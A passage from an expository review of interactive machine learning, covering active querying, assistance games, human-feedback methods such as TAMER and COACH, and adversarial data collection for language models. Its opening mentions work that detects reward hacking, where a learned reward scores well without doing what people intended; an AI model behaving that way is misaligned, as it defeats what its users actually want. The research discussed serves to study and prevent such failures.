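Brown reports that a learned, simplified representation of what the robot sees cuts the time needed to infer rewards from days to a few minutes, using a small number of comparisons. The uncertainty helps in choosing questions, and it also helps detect when a learned reward function leads to reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the person intended. Brown describes the method as the first practical way to detect this automatically. In related work, one supervisor can look after a fleet of robots because the robots ask for help selectively and the software limits how often she has to switch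 between them.

Comparisons are still a slow way to communicate. The system could instead ask a user whether a smooth ride matters. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question a robot might ask: a label query ("did I do this right?"), a demonstration query ("can you show me from here?") and a feature query ("does the colour matter?"). One answer to a feature query can replace several labelled examples. People seem to know this. Georgia Tech reported that when volunteers played the part of the robot in one of Cakmak's experiments, about 82% of their questions were feature queries.

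Language models make it practical for a learner to ask almost any question. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, a framework in which a language model interviews a person in free-form questions and answers to find out what she wants from a task. A model that recommends articles, for instance, could ask whether she wants news about her own city even when little has happened there. Compared with supervised learning, active learning and prompting, the interviews took people less effort and sometimes captured what they wanted more accurately, though the paper calls this evidence initial.

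The experiment is better evidence that asking questions helps than that a learner knows where it is uncertain. The learner generated its questions from simple prompts, without calculating how much each answer would reveal, and the paper proposes adding explicit measures of uncertainty as future work. It also notes that tasks such as software design and medical decisions have more constraints and more unusual cases than the ones it studied. An interview about those tasks would have to cover the important cases before the person lost patience.

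### When asking is better than acting

Expected information gain ignores what an answer is worth. An assistant could learn a great deal by asking about its user's taste in fonts, even when a question about her travel plans would stop it from booking the wrong flight. Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, account for the value of the answer. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine assigns a probability to each goal she might have, and it can act, ask, or watch what she does.

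In the simplest case, the user has one of two possible goals. An assistant has to book her either a morning or an evening train, and it doesn't know which she wants. The right train is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and answering a question reduces that value by 1. If the assistant thinks both trains are equally likely to be right, booking at once is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Even if the user misread the question one time in five, asking would be worth 8 − 1 = 7 on average.

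Let *p* be the probability of the likelier train. Booking at once is worth 10*p*, so the assistant should ask when *p* is below 0.9 and book when it is above. At 95% it should book, since 9.5 is more than the 9 that asking is worth. But if a wrong ticket is worth −100 to the user, booking at 95% is worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the assistant should ask. The decision changes because a mistake does more harm, even though the expected information gain from the question is about 0.29 bits in both cases.

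This explains why a helpful machine would ask questions but limit how many it asks. The machine shares the user's reward, so the time she spends answering lowers its reward too. The argument holds without an extra rule requiring the machine to defer to her, but only if the probabilities are realistic.

For years researchers solved such games only in simple settings, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have and also needs a model of how she behaves. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues took on a far larger game, set in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. An assistant helps a person build something without knowing the plan, and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant plans with a method adapted from AlphaZero, a program for board games, and uses a neural network to predict the person's actions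 and the rewards. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. The result shows that a machine can be useful while it is unsure of the goal, but it is weaker evidence for asking people questions, because the assistant got its information from what they built.

### How people react to constant questions

A fixed penalty of 1 per question is a convenient assumption. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) examined how people actually respond when a robot keeps asking questions. They had 24 people teach Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and a voice, using 24 paper pieces of different colours, shapes and sizes. Each concept they taught was a rule about two pieces, one placed above the other. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour.

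The teacher arranged two shapes and told Simon that this was or was not a house. She could also test Simon by asking whether it was one. Each person taught one concept in each of four modes:

- **No questions.** Simon learned only from the teacher's examples.
- **Constant questions.** After every example, Simon asked her to replace one of the shapes with another, so that she would label the new pair.
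- **Conditional questions.** Simon asked only if the last example had taught it nothing or if few informative examples were left.
- **Questions on request.** Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

People could ignore Simon's questions in all modes. The researchers measured how well Simon learned and how long the lesson took, and had the teachers rate their experience on scales from 1 to 7. Cakmak's thesis gives the results:

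| | No questions | Constant | Conditional | On request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the learned concept (F1 score) | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Teachers whose robot learned the exact concept | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Average time in minutes | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Who had control (1 = teacher, 7 = robot) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| How clearly the teacher knew what Simon had learned (7 = clearest) | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
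| Enjoyment (7 = highest) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The F1 score combines the share of accepted cases that really were houses with the share of real houses that Simon accepted. Questions greatly improved both this score and the number of concepts that Simon learned exactly. Without questions, people lost track of which combinations they had already shown.

Cakmak and colleagues had suspected that constant questions would annoy people and give them a worse picture of what the robot knew. Some comments fit this. One teacher found the questions "annoying", another "lost track of what I was trying to teach", and a third said the mode "turned my brain off". But the ratings did not support the suspicion. Teachers rated their picture of Simon's knowledge about one point higher with constant questions than with none, although this difference was not statistically significant, and they enjoyed the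 lesson no less. Constant questions did shift the sense of control significantly towards the robot compared with every other mode.

The idea that questions make teachers stop paying attention comes partly from an earlier pilot with nine people, described in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz. In that version the robot, Simon, couldn't speak and asked questions by pointing, looking and lighting up its ears. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misunderstood them. One who understood them followed every suggestion and said he had stopped keeping track of what the robot could still get wrong. He taught all four concepts perfectly, so it is hard to call that a failure. But he had no independent way of noticing if the robot's questions had misled him, and when the questions stopped he was sceptical enough to run a lot of tests.

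In the larger study, teachers in the mode without questions overestimated Simon's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, so some stopped too early. In the modes with questions, they underestimated it by 4 to 6 points and kept teaching after Simon had finished learning. This is one reason the questions saved no significant amount of time.

Cakmak and colleagues recommend that teacher and robot share the initiative. People had to choose between the two shared modes, without the option of constant questions. Two thirds preferred to let Simon ask on request, and the rest preferred conditional questions because these took less effort. The shared modes gave teachers more control with little loss of accuracy, but they didn't make people more willing to answer. Teachers answered 79% of the constant questions, 69% of the conditional ones and 66% of those they had requested.

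This seems to be because people noticed bad questions. Simon could request only one replacement at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for an intermediate pair that would teach it nothing. About a quarter of the conditional questions were like this, and teachers ignored most of them. Some teachers tested Simon on the pair first and found that it already knew the answer. Cakmak and colleagues advise designers to avoid such questions, since they make people doubt the useful ones, and to decide early who leads.

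Practice and the difficulty of the concepts may account for part of the gap in the table between the mode without questions and the other three, because everybody taught without questions first and each mode had its own concept. The order of the other three modes varied between people.

In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) also give a mathematical reason for teacher and learner to share the choice of examples, using concepts of the "house" kind. If objects have six yes-or-no features, a concept can require, forbid or ignore each one, so there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 possible concepts. A learner needs to ask at least 10 membership queries, because each answer at best halves the possibilities, and in the worst case it may need to ask about all 64 objects. A good teacher never needs more than seven examples. If three features matter, she needs only five, two positive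 examples that differ in all the irrelevant features and one negative example for each feature that matters. Ordinary people rarely teach like this without help, as the six successes out of 24 show, so a learner that asks questions when useful examples run out can make up for much of what they miss.

### Mistakes that the learner doesn't ask about

All of these selection rules use the learner's own probabilities, so they can miss cases where the learner is confident and wrong. This is the most serious weakness of the view that the learner knows best where it is uncertain. Suppose the phone filter is 99% sure that any message from an unknown number is junk, and one such message comes from a hospital. The entropy of its label is 0.08 bits, so uncertainty sampling ranks it behind every message the filter is less sure about. With a large pool, the filter may never ask about it.

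Expected information gain has the same blind spot. Suppose the filter gives a probability of 1% to the theory that some unknown numbers matter, and each theory predicts a definite answer for the hospital's message. The expected gain from the question is then 0.08 bits, much less than the 0.296 bits for the manager's message about the party. If the unlikely theory is true, though, the answer would provide −log<sub>2</sub> 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. If the filter has no such theory at all, the expected gain is exactly zero. The cut-off learner that rounded its inputs had no such theory, and it stopped asking after three questions.

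In an assistance game, overconfidence directly harms the user. When the booking assistant is 95% sure, it books without asking because it expects 9.5 from booking and only 9 from asking. If it is right only 60% of the time when it is 95% sure, booking is worth 6, and it should have asked. More computation doesn't help if the assistant plans with the wrong probabilities.

Even a learner with accurate probabilities can need many questions to find a rare exception. In a standard example from the theory of active learning, the cases lie around a circle and the rule accepts all of them except a small slice, say 1% of the circle. The slice could be in any of 100 separate places, and a question that misses it rules out only one of them. The learner needs about 50 questions on average to hit the slice, however cleverly it chooses them. Somebody who already knows where the slice is can show it with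 one example.

Developers can reserve some of the labels for randomly chosen cases, which can reveal mistakes the learner makes with confidence. This works well for common mistakes, and labeling the 299 random cases is a modest amount of work, but finding rare mistakes takes a discouraging number of cases, as it did with Angluin's substitute test. The phone's owner may remember at once that the hospital calls from an unknown number, but she has no way to tell a filter that accepts only answers to its own questions.

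## The case for a human who shapes the learner as it acts

If the phone's owner saw the filter silence the hospital's message, she could correct it at once, without waiting for a question. Supporters of interactive training think that, in general, a person who watches the learner should teach it better than someone who labels examples without seeing what it does, because she can see its mistakes and address them.

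### Painting over mistakes

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) presented Crayons, a program for interface designers who want a camera to follow something, such as a hand, but know nothing about image processing. The designer paints a few pixels of a photograph as "skin" and a few as "background". Crayons trains a classifier on them and colours the rest of the picture with its predictions. The designer paints over the wrong predictions, and Crayons trains again. In one example, the first classifier labelled too much of the picture as background, so the user painted more skin where it had failed. The second classifier found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin, and another round of painting corrected this.

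Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take no more than three seconds, so they accepted a weaker learning algorithm. Crayons uses a decision tree, which sorts pixels through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the redness is above some threshold. Finding the best threshold for each of about 175 properties of a pixel was too slow on their computers, so the program searched only the middle fifth of the values. The resulting trees learned less from the same pixels, but users reached a good classifier sooner because they could correct the trees so quickly.

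Five people with brief training used Crayons to build four classifiers, stopping when 98% of the pixels matched labels that Fails and Olsen had made by hand. On average they needed 39 seconds for a laser spot, about a minute for a robot car, two and a half minutes for paper cards and just over five minutes for skin. Users who painted a little and then checked the result finished sooner than those who painted many pixels between rounds. Four of the five said they had focused on which pixels the classifier got right or wrong.

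That fits the claim, but there were only five people, and they chose their own way of working, so the faster ones may just have been better at the task. The 98% was also measured on the images they were painting on. The result shows how fast a user can get the classifier to match her labels on those images, which is what Fails and Olsen wanted, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on new ones.

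### What people learn while they teach

Wekinator is a program for building musical instruments that respond to gestures. A user makes a gesture in front of a webcam or other sensor, chooses the sound it should produce, and repeats this for a few more gestures. The program then trains a model that also produces sounds for the gestures in between, and the user plays the instrument to find out what the model has learned. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) observed seven composers over ten weekly meetings, 21 students on a course, and a professional cellist who taught the program to recognise her bow strokes from sensors in the bow.

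The cellist's sessions are the best evidence here that watching a learner reveals faults that a test on stored examples misses. She played with every new version of a model and rated it from 1 to 10. Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her ratings with cross-validation scores, which come from repeatedly training on some of the labelled examples and testing on the rest. For four of the six models they compared, the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74, so she tended to prefer the versions of those models with lower scores.

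Her early training data explain this. In one version, every example of one bow position had the wrong label. The program learned the wrong labels easily and scored well, but the model was useless when she played. In other cases she had probably changed something else along with the stroke, such as the string, and the model had learned to recognise the string. Each correlation rests on only a few versions, so the exact values mean little. But a test that used the same wrong labels could not have exposed them. She noticed the problems by playing, fixed them, and rated her final model 10 in all four cases.

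The users changed as well. Ten students reported learning to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a motion sensor all the way. One of the cellist's models kept confusing spiccato with ricochet, two ways of bouncing the bow on the string. She found that her spiccato was too close to ricochet and adjusted it, which improved both the model and the sound of the cello.

Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because a model failed to learn the first ones or because it did something unexpected that they liked. Changing the goal is fine for a musical instrument, since the player decides what counts as a good one. But if someone training a medical alarm lowered her aims because the model failed to meet them, she would end up satisfied with a worse alarm.

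### TAMER predicts approval

Users of Crayons know the right answer for every pixel, but a person watching a robot or a game may only know whether it is doing well. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that most people can't fly a helicopter well enough to demonstrate it but can judge how well something else flies it. A trainer may also know that an action was bad without knowing exactly why. Knox and Stone's method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), therefore needs only evaluative feedback, which the trainer gives with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval.

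TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action for which it predicts the most approval. In the version they tested, the prediction is a weighted sum, and each piece of feedback corrects the weights:

prediction = *w* · *f*(*s*,*a*)

error = *h* − prediction

*w* ← *w* + α × error × *f*(*s*,*a*)

- *s* is the situation and *a* is the action that the learner took in it.
- *f*(*s*,*a*) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the action in that situation, and *w* is a list with one weight for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.
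- *h* is the trainer's feedback, positive for approval and negative for disapproval.
- α is the step size, a small positive number that determines how far one piece of feedback moves the weights.

Suppose a move in Tetris has a single feature with value 1 and weight 0.2. The trainer approves, so *h* is 1 and the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.28, and the learner will predict a little more approval for such moves.

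If the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER doesn't change its weights, because she may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. TAMER doesn't need to try actions at random. When the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the action's predicted approval eventually falls below that of another, and the learner switches. But it may never discover a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

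TAMER also considers only the approval it expects for the next action. Most reinforcement learning algorithms add up the rewards they expect over time, multiplying each one by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of waiting. The University of Texas at Austin's description of TAMER gives its discount factor as 0. Knox and Stone defend this on the grounds that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects when she judges an action.

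People need time to react, so when the learner acts several times a second, feedback arrives after it has moved on. TAMER spreads the feedback over recent actions. Each action receives a share, called its credit, equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

credit = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability density of a reaction time of *x* seconds. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If feedback arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER then multiplies each action's features by its credit, adds up the results, and uses the sum in place of *f*(*s*,*a*)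 in the update.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, where a player clears lines by filling them with falling pieces. After two practice runs, their learners cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
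|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The trainers gave the learner a very fast start, but its score stayed far below the highest. Most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further. Sutton's argument about computation fits the last two rows well, since a computer can play thousands of games without tiring a trainer. A fast start matters more when every bad attempt risks damage, as it does with a car or a robot.

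In the other test, 19 people trained learners on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to get out. Over 20 attempts, their learners took less total time on average than two versions of a standard algorithm. After the first five attempts, however, the better-tuned version did about as well as the human-trained learners, and somewhat better than those of the five worst trainers.

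### COACH compares an action with the learner's habits

TAMER treats feedback as a fixed score for an action. Knox and Stone suspected that people change their scores, expecting more as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

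The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds it behaved as the participant expected, and in the third it always took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). On average, they rated the first step of the third round positively only if they saw it as progress. Its average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad in the first two rounds, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

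MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the *advantage* of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(*s*,*a*) = Q(*s*,*a*) − V(*s*)

Q(*s*,*a*) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* now and then follows its current policy. V(*s*) is what it can expect if it follows that policy from the start, so the advantage measures how much better or worse the action is than what the learner usually does. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10:

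| The dog's current habit | V | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks through the green squares | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes the detour half the time and the shortest path half the time | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| Always takes the shortest path | 10 | −4 | 0 |

A trainer who follows this table rewards the detour while it is an improvement and discourages it later, as animal trainers do. Her praise for the best action also falls to zero once the dog has adopted it, so she can stop giving feedback without signaling that the lesson is over. Someone who labels the detour in a file can't give this kind of feedback, because the right label depends on what the learner currently does.

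COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") is their algorithm for learning from such judgements. It doesn't predict feedback. It uses the feedback to change the probability of the action directly:

θ ← θ + α × *h* × ∇π(*s*,*a*) / π(*s*,*a*)

As before, *h* is the feedback and α is the step size. θ are the adjustable numbers in the learner's policy, and π(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient ∇π(*s*,*a*) is the direction in which a small change to θ raises that probability fastest. Dividing by π(*s*,*a*) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often.

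Suppose a robot can stay or move, and at first it chooses each half the time. Its policy stores a preference number for each action, both starting at 0, and the probability of staying is σ(stay − move), where σ is the logistic function from the section on fixed data. The robot stays and gets feedback of +1. With a step size of 1, the rule raises the preference for staying to 0.5 and lowers the preference for moving to −0.5, so the probability of staying rises to σ(1), or 73%. Feedback of −1 would have lowered it to 27%.

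For real-time training, COACH assigns feedback to the action from a fixed number *d* of steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of what the learner has done:

*e* ← λ*e* + ∇π(*s*,*a*) / π(*s*,*a*)

θ ← θ + α × *h* × *e*

In the first line, *s* and *a* are the situation and action from *d* steps ago. Each step multiplies the older entries in the trace *e* by a factor λ between 0 and 1. A trainer can comment on the last moment with a trace that fades quickly and reward a whole sequence with one that fades slowly.

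MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, −1 or +4. The researchers set the delay to six steps, about 0.2 seconds. For +1 and −1 they set λ to 0.95, so an action's weight in the trace halves in about 0.45 seconds. For +4 they set it to 0.9999, so the weight takes nearly four minutes to halve.

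The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time to check them. For one behaviour, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave +4 for everything it had done on the way. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, and it tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting on purpose. They trained the robot to stay when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed. After they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

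TAMER's update rule explains this odd result. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 3 for staying and 2.5 for moving, and the trainer gives a single +1 for staying. The error is 1 − 3 = −2, so with a step size of 0.5 the prediction for staying falls to 2, below the prediction for moving. Praise weaker than predicted lowers TAMER's estimate of an action, whereas under COACH's rule any praise makes the action more likely.

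The robot results are promising but not conclusive, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew exactly how COACH interprets feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues also found that COACH can behave sub-optimally when the feedback equals the advantage, although MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback leads it to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Shah and colleagues found the same problem with feedback about the immediate reward or the correct policy. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

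### When praise adds up

Before TAMER, researchers often gave a person's feedback to a standard algorithm as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) set out to test whether human feedback suits such algorithms. It often suits them poorly, partly because people praise more than they punish. According to Amershi and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal observed this strong tendency in 2008, and Knox and Stone confirmed it in 2012 in experiments that included people teaching a simulated frog to find water.

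The tendency is harmful when reaching the goal ends the task. If a trainer gives +1 for every step, a frog that reaches the water in five steps earns 5, while one that wanders for 20 steps earns 20. Knox and Stone found that many learners that add up their rewards avoid the goal their trainers are teaching them to reach.

Praising good steps more than pointless ones doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for a hop towards the water and +0.5 for a harmless hop to the side. One hop from the water, the frog can finish and earn 1, or it can hop sideways forever and earn 0.5 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, hopping sideways is worth 5. The frog prefers to finish only if γ is below 0.5. TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, so a frog trained with it would hop into the water.

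This is a good reason for a learner to be short-sighted, but a short-sighted learner learns which actions the trainer approved of without learning where they were supposed to lead, so it has little basis for choosing another path when the usual one is blocked. In 2013 Knox and Stone published an algorithm that learns successfully from long-term human reward. According to Amershi and colleagues, learners trained with it coped better with changes in their surroundings and behaved more appropriately in unfamiliar situations than short-sighted ones.

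MacGlashan and colleagues note that this approach needs a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of a task. One possible treatment is to let the learner expect more praise in the next round. The frog that reaches the water then keeps earning 1 per hop instead of 0.5 and no longer loses anything by finishing.

COACH's basic rule is robust to some kinds of excess praise. If the trainer adds the same extra praise whatever the learner does in a given situation, the extra updates cancel on average. A slowly fading trace makes the rule less robust, because earlier actions then get credit for praise that the learner receives by lingering.

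People don't always rate generously. In the dog experiment, two of the three groups gave the critical step a negative rating on average, and both were watching a dog that had failed to improve. A designer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

### Praise for what should happen next

In Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 study, people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. They gave feedback by dragging the mouse, with longer drags for stronger praise or criticism, and could click on an object to show that the feedback was about it. The instructions said they couldn't tell the robot what to do, but there was evidence that they praised objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl within its reach.

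A standard algorithm treats praise meant to guide the robot's next action as a reward for its last one. If the robot has just turned away from the flour and the user praises the bowl, the algorithm reinforces turning away from the flour. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm so that people could guide the robot's next action, and the robot then learned significantly better. Telling users more firmly not to give guidance would have lost useful information.

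Amershi and colleagues describe another experiment, by Kaochar and colleagues in 2011, in which people taught missions to a simulated drone whose responses were secretly controlled by a researcher. The teachers could demonstrate, give feedback, provide an example of a concept, or test the drone at any time. None taught by feedback alone. They generally used it after another method, which suggests that approval and disapproval work best for refining something the learner can already partly do. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly propose that COACH use demonstrations to give the robot a starting policy and then feedback to adjust it.

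### Robots and large datasets

Baraka and colleagues warn that robotics is moving away from this kind of teaching, and that interactive learning is "in danger of being pushed aside" by the search for a general-purpose robot that works out of the box after training on massive datasets. Increasingly, people record demonstrations and robots learn from them in isolation.

Proponents of interactive training mainly argue that no robot trained in advance will be ready for every home. A robot will meet situations its training didn't cover, and users will want things done their own way. A robotic wheelchair, for example, could adjust how it drives as its user reacts to the ride. Proponents also expect a human teacher to reduce the number of examples a robot needs and to keep it from dangerous experiments, in some cases by taking over while it acts.

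Baraka and colleagues work on interactive robot learning, and their paper came out of workshops on the subject. They call it a vision and a call to action rather than a survey, so it doesn't measure how much work large datasets have displaced. Their argument is also compatible with using large datasets. A robot could learn general skills from recordings first and a household's preferences from its owner afterwards, and the few lessons an owner is willing to give would probably teach it more that way.

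Language may be the best way to give those lessons. In 2009 Knox and Stone rejected spoken advice for ordinary users because machines couldn't understand unrestricted speech, and many systems required people to write their advice in a programming or scripting language. Large language models have removed much of that obstacle. Baraka and colleagues point out that a sentence can replace several other signals and can also explain the cause of a mistake. "Not that cup, it's still hot" expresses disapproval, rules out an action and gives a reason that also applies to a hot pan. Pressing TAMER's disapproval key wouldn't show whether the problem was the cup, the robot's grip or its speed.

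The robot still has to connect the words to what it can see and do, a problem called grounding. Baraka and colleagues describe a system by Ahn and colleagues that multiplies two estimates for each of the robot's skills. A language model estimates the probability that the skill fits the instruction, and a value function estimates the chance that the skill will succeed in the current situation. Suppose a robot is wiping up a spill with a user's good towel, and she tells it to use the sponge instead. The language model might give 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "go to the kitchen". If the sponge is in the kitchen, the value function might give them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen first.

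This makes the robot obey the correction but doesn't change what it will do at the next spill. For the correction to become training, the system would also have to store it or update the policy, and decide whether the correction applies to only this towel, all towels, or anything the owner would mind getting dirty.

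## The case for a human who questions the learner and trains on its failures

The owner of the good towel can correct her robot only after it has reached for the towel. Waiting is a poor plan when a mistake is rare or dangerous, so some supporters of interactive training prefer to go looking for mistakes. Their method is a cycle:

1. The developer trains a model.
2. People try inputs of their own on it and look for cases it gets wrong.
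3. They label the failures, and other people often check the labels.
4. The developer adds the labelled cases to the training data and retrains the model.
5. People search again, now against the improved model.

Researchers call this *adversarial data collection*, or *red-teaming* when the aim is to find harmful behaviour.

### Why searching finds what sampling misses

Suppose a model fails on one case in 100,000. A tester who checks 10,000 random cases has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of seeing no failures. She would have to check roughly 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A popular system may handle hundreds of millions of requests, and every hundred million would contain about 1,000 failures.

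Failures tend to cluster, though. Suppose they all occur in one kind of case, which makes up one in 10,000 cases, and the model gets a tenth of those wrong. The overall failure rate is still one in 100,000. But a person who suspects this kind of case and tests only examples of it has a 95% chance of finding a failure within 29 tries. Even if she tested 100 kinds of case before finding the right one, with 29 tries each, she would need only 2,900 tries, about a hundredth of what random testing takes.

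The owner of the phone filter is in this position when she remembers that the hospital calls from an unknown number. In Angluin's equivalence query, the teacher must produce a counterexample, and the owner does this by guesswork. The saving depends on how good her guesses are, and a kind of failure that nobody thinks of stays hidden. Her success rate is also a poor measure of how often the filter fails in ordinary use, because she deliberately chose difficult cases.

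### Three rounds of trying to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the cycle three times on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. A paid worker received a passage and one of these three answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model chose another. After each attempt she saw the probability the model gave each answer, so she could adjust her next statement. Other workers then checked the statements that had fooled the model.

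One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew what the goose was called. This follows from the passage, but the model classified it as "neither".

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Share of statements that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
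| Average number of attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed failure, in seconds | 199 | 355 | 284 |

The model became harder to fool. The share of attempts that fooled it rose slightly in round 3 because that round used a wider range of texts. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the first two rounds, the share fell to 6.9%. The new data doesn't explain all of the improvement, however, because Nie and colleagues also replaced their first model, BERT, with a stronger one, RoBERTa, after round 1.

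A second comparison avoids that problem by replacing part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with adversarial examples while keeping the total amount the same. Accuracy rose from 48% to 73% on failures from round 1 and from 31% to 41% on failures from round 3, and it hardly changed on two ordinary tests. Guessing would score 33%, so the model still did poorly on the later failures.

### When training on failures makes a model worse

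The ordinary examples in that comparison came from older datasets, which different people had written under different conditions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They used Dynabench, a platform where people write examples while a live model answers them. The study involved 984 workers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

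Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned the question writers to three groups. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another an ELECTRA model, and the third worked without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and the first two groups earned another 15 cents for every question that fooled the model.

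The researchers then trained fresh copies of BERT on three sets of about 11,300 questions each. The table gives the share of questions that these copies answered exactly right on three outside collections:

| Training questions | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Wikipedia questions (SQuAD) | Questions written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 23.5% | 42.6% | 11.0% |
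| A random selection by people trying to fool BERT | 30.3% | 51.9% | 12.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 35.1% | 56.4% | 9.1% |

Across 12 such collections, ordinary questions trained BERT significantly better on nine. The adversarial questions were mostly useful for answering other adversarial questions.

The types of question explain much of this. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. A model trained only on its failures therefore learns from an unrepresentative sample of the cases it will face. If the owner of the phone filter trained it only on the unknown numbers that mattered, it would learn to ring for every unknown number. The damage was smaller when Kaushik and colleagues added the adversarial questions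 to 23,100 existing ones.

They had collected all their questions against models that never changed, so a worker who found a trick could keep using it. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens over many rounds of data collection. They returned to natural language inference, with only two possible answers, and used just ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, another against a fixed model, and a third against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds.

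The test consisted of about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without consulting a model. After four rounds, ordinary data had produced the most accurate model. After 20, the model trained on data from the third group was the most accurate. It scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because the gains from ordinary data soon levelled off.

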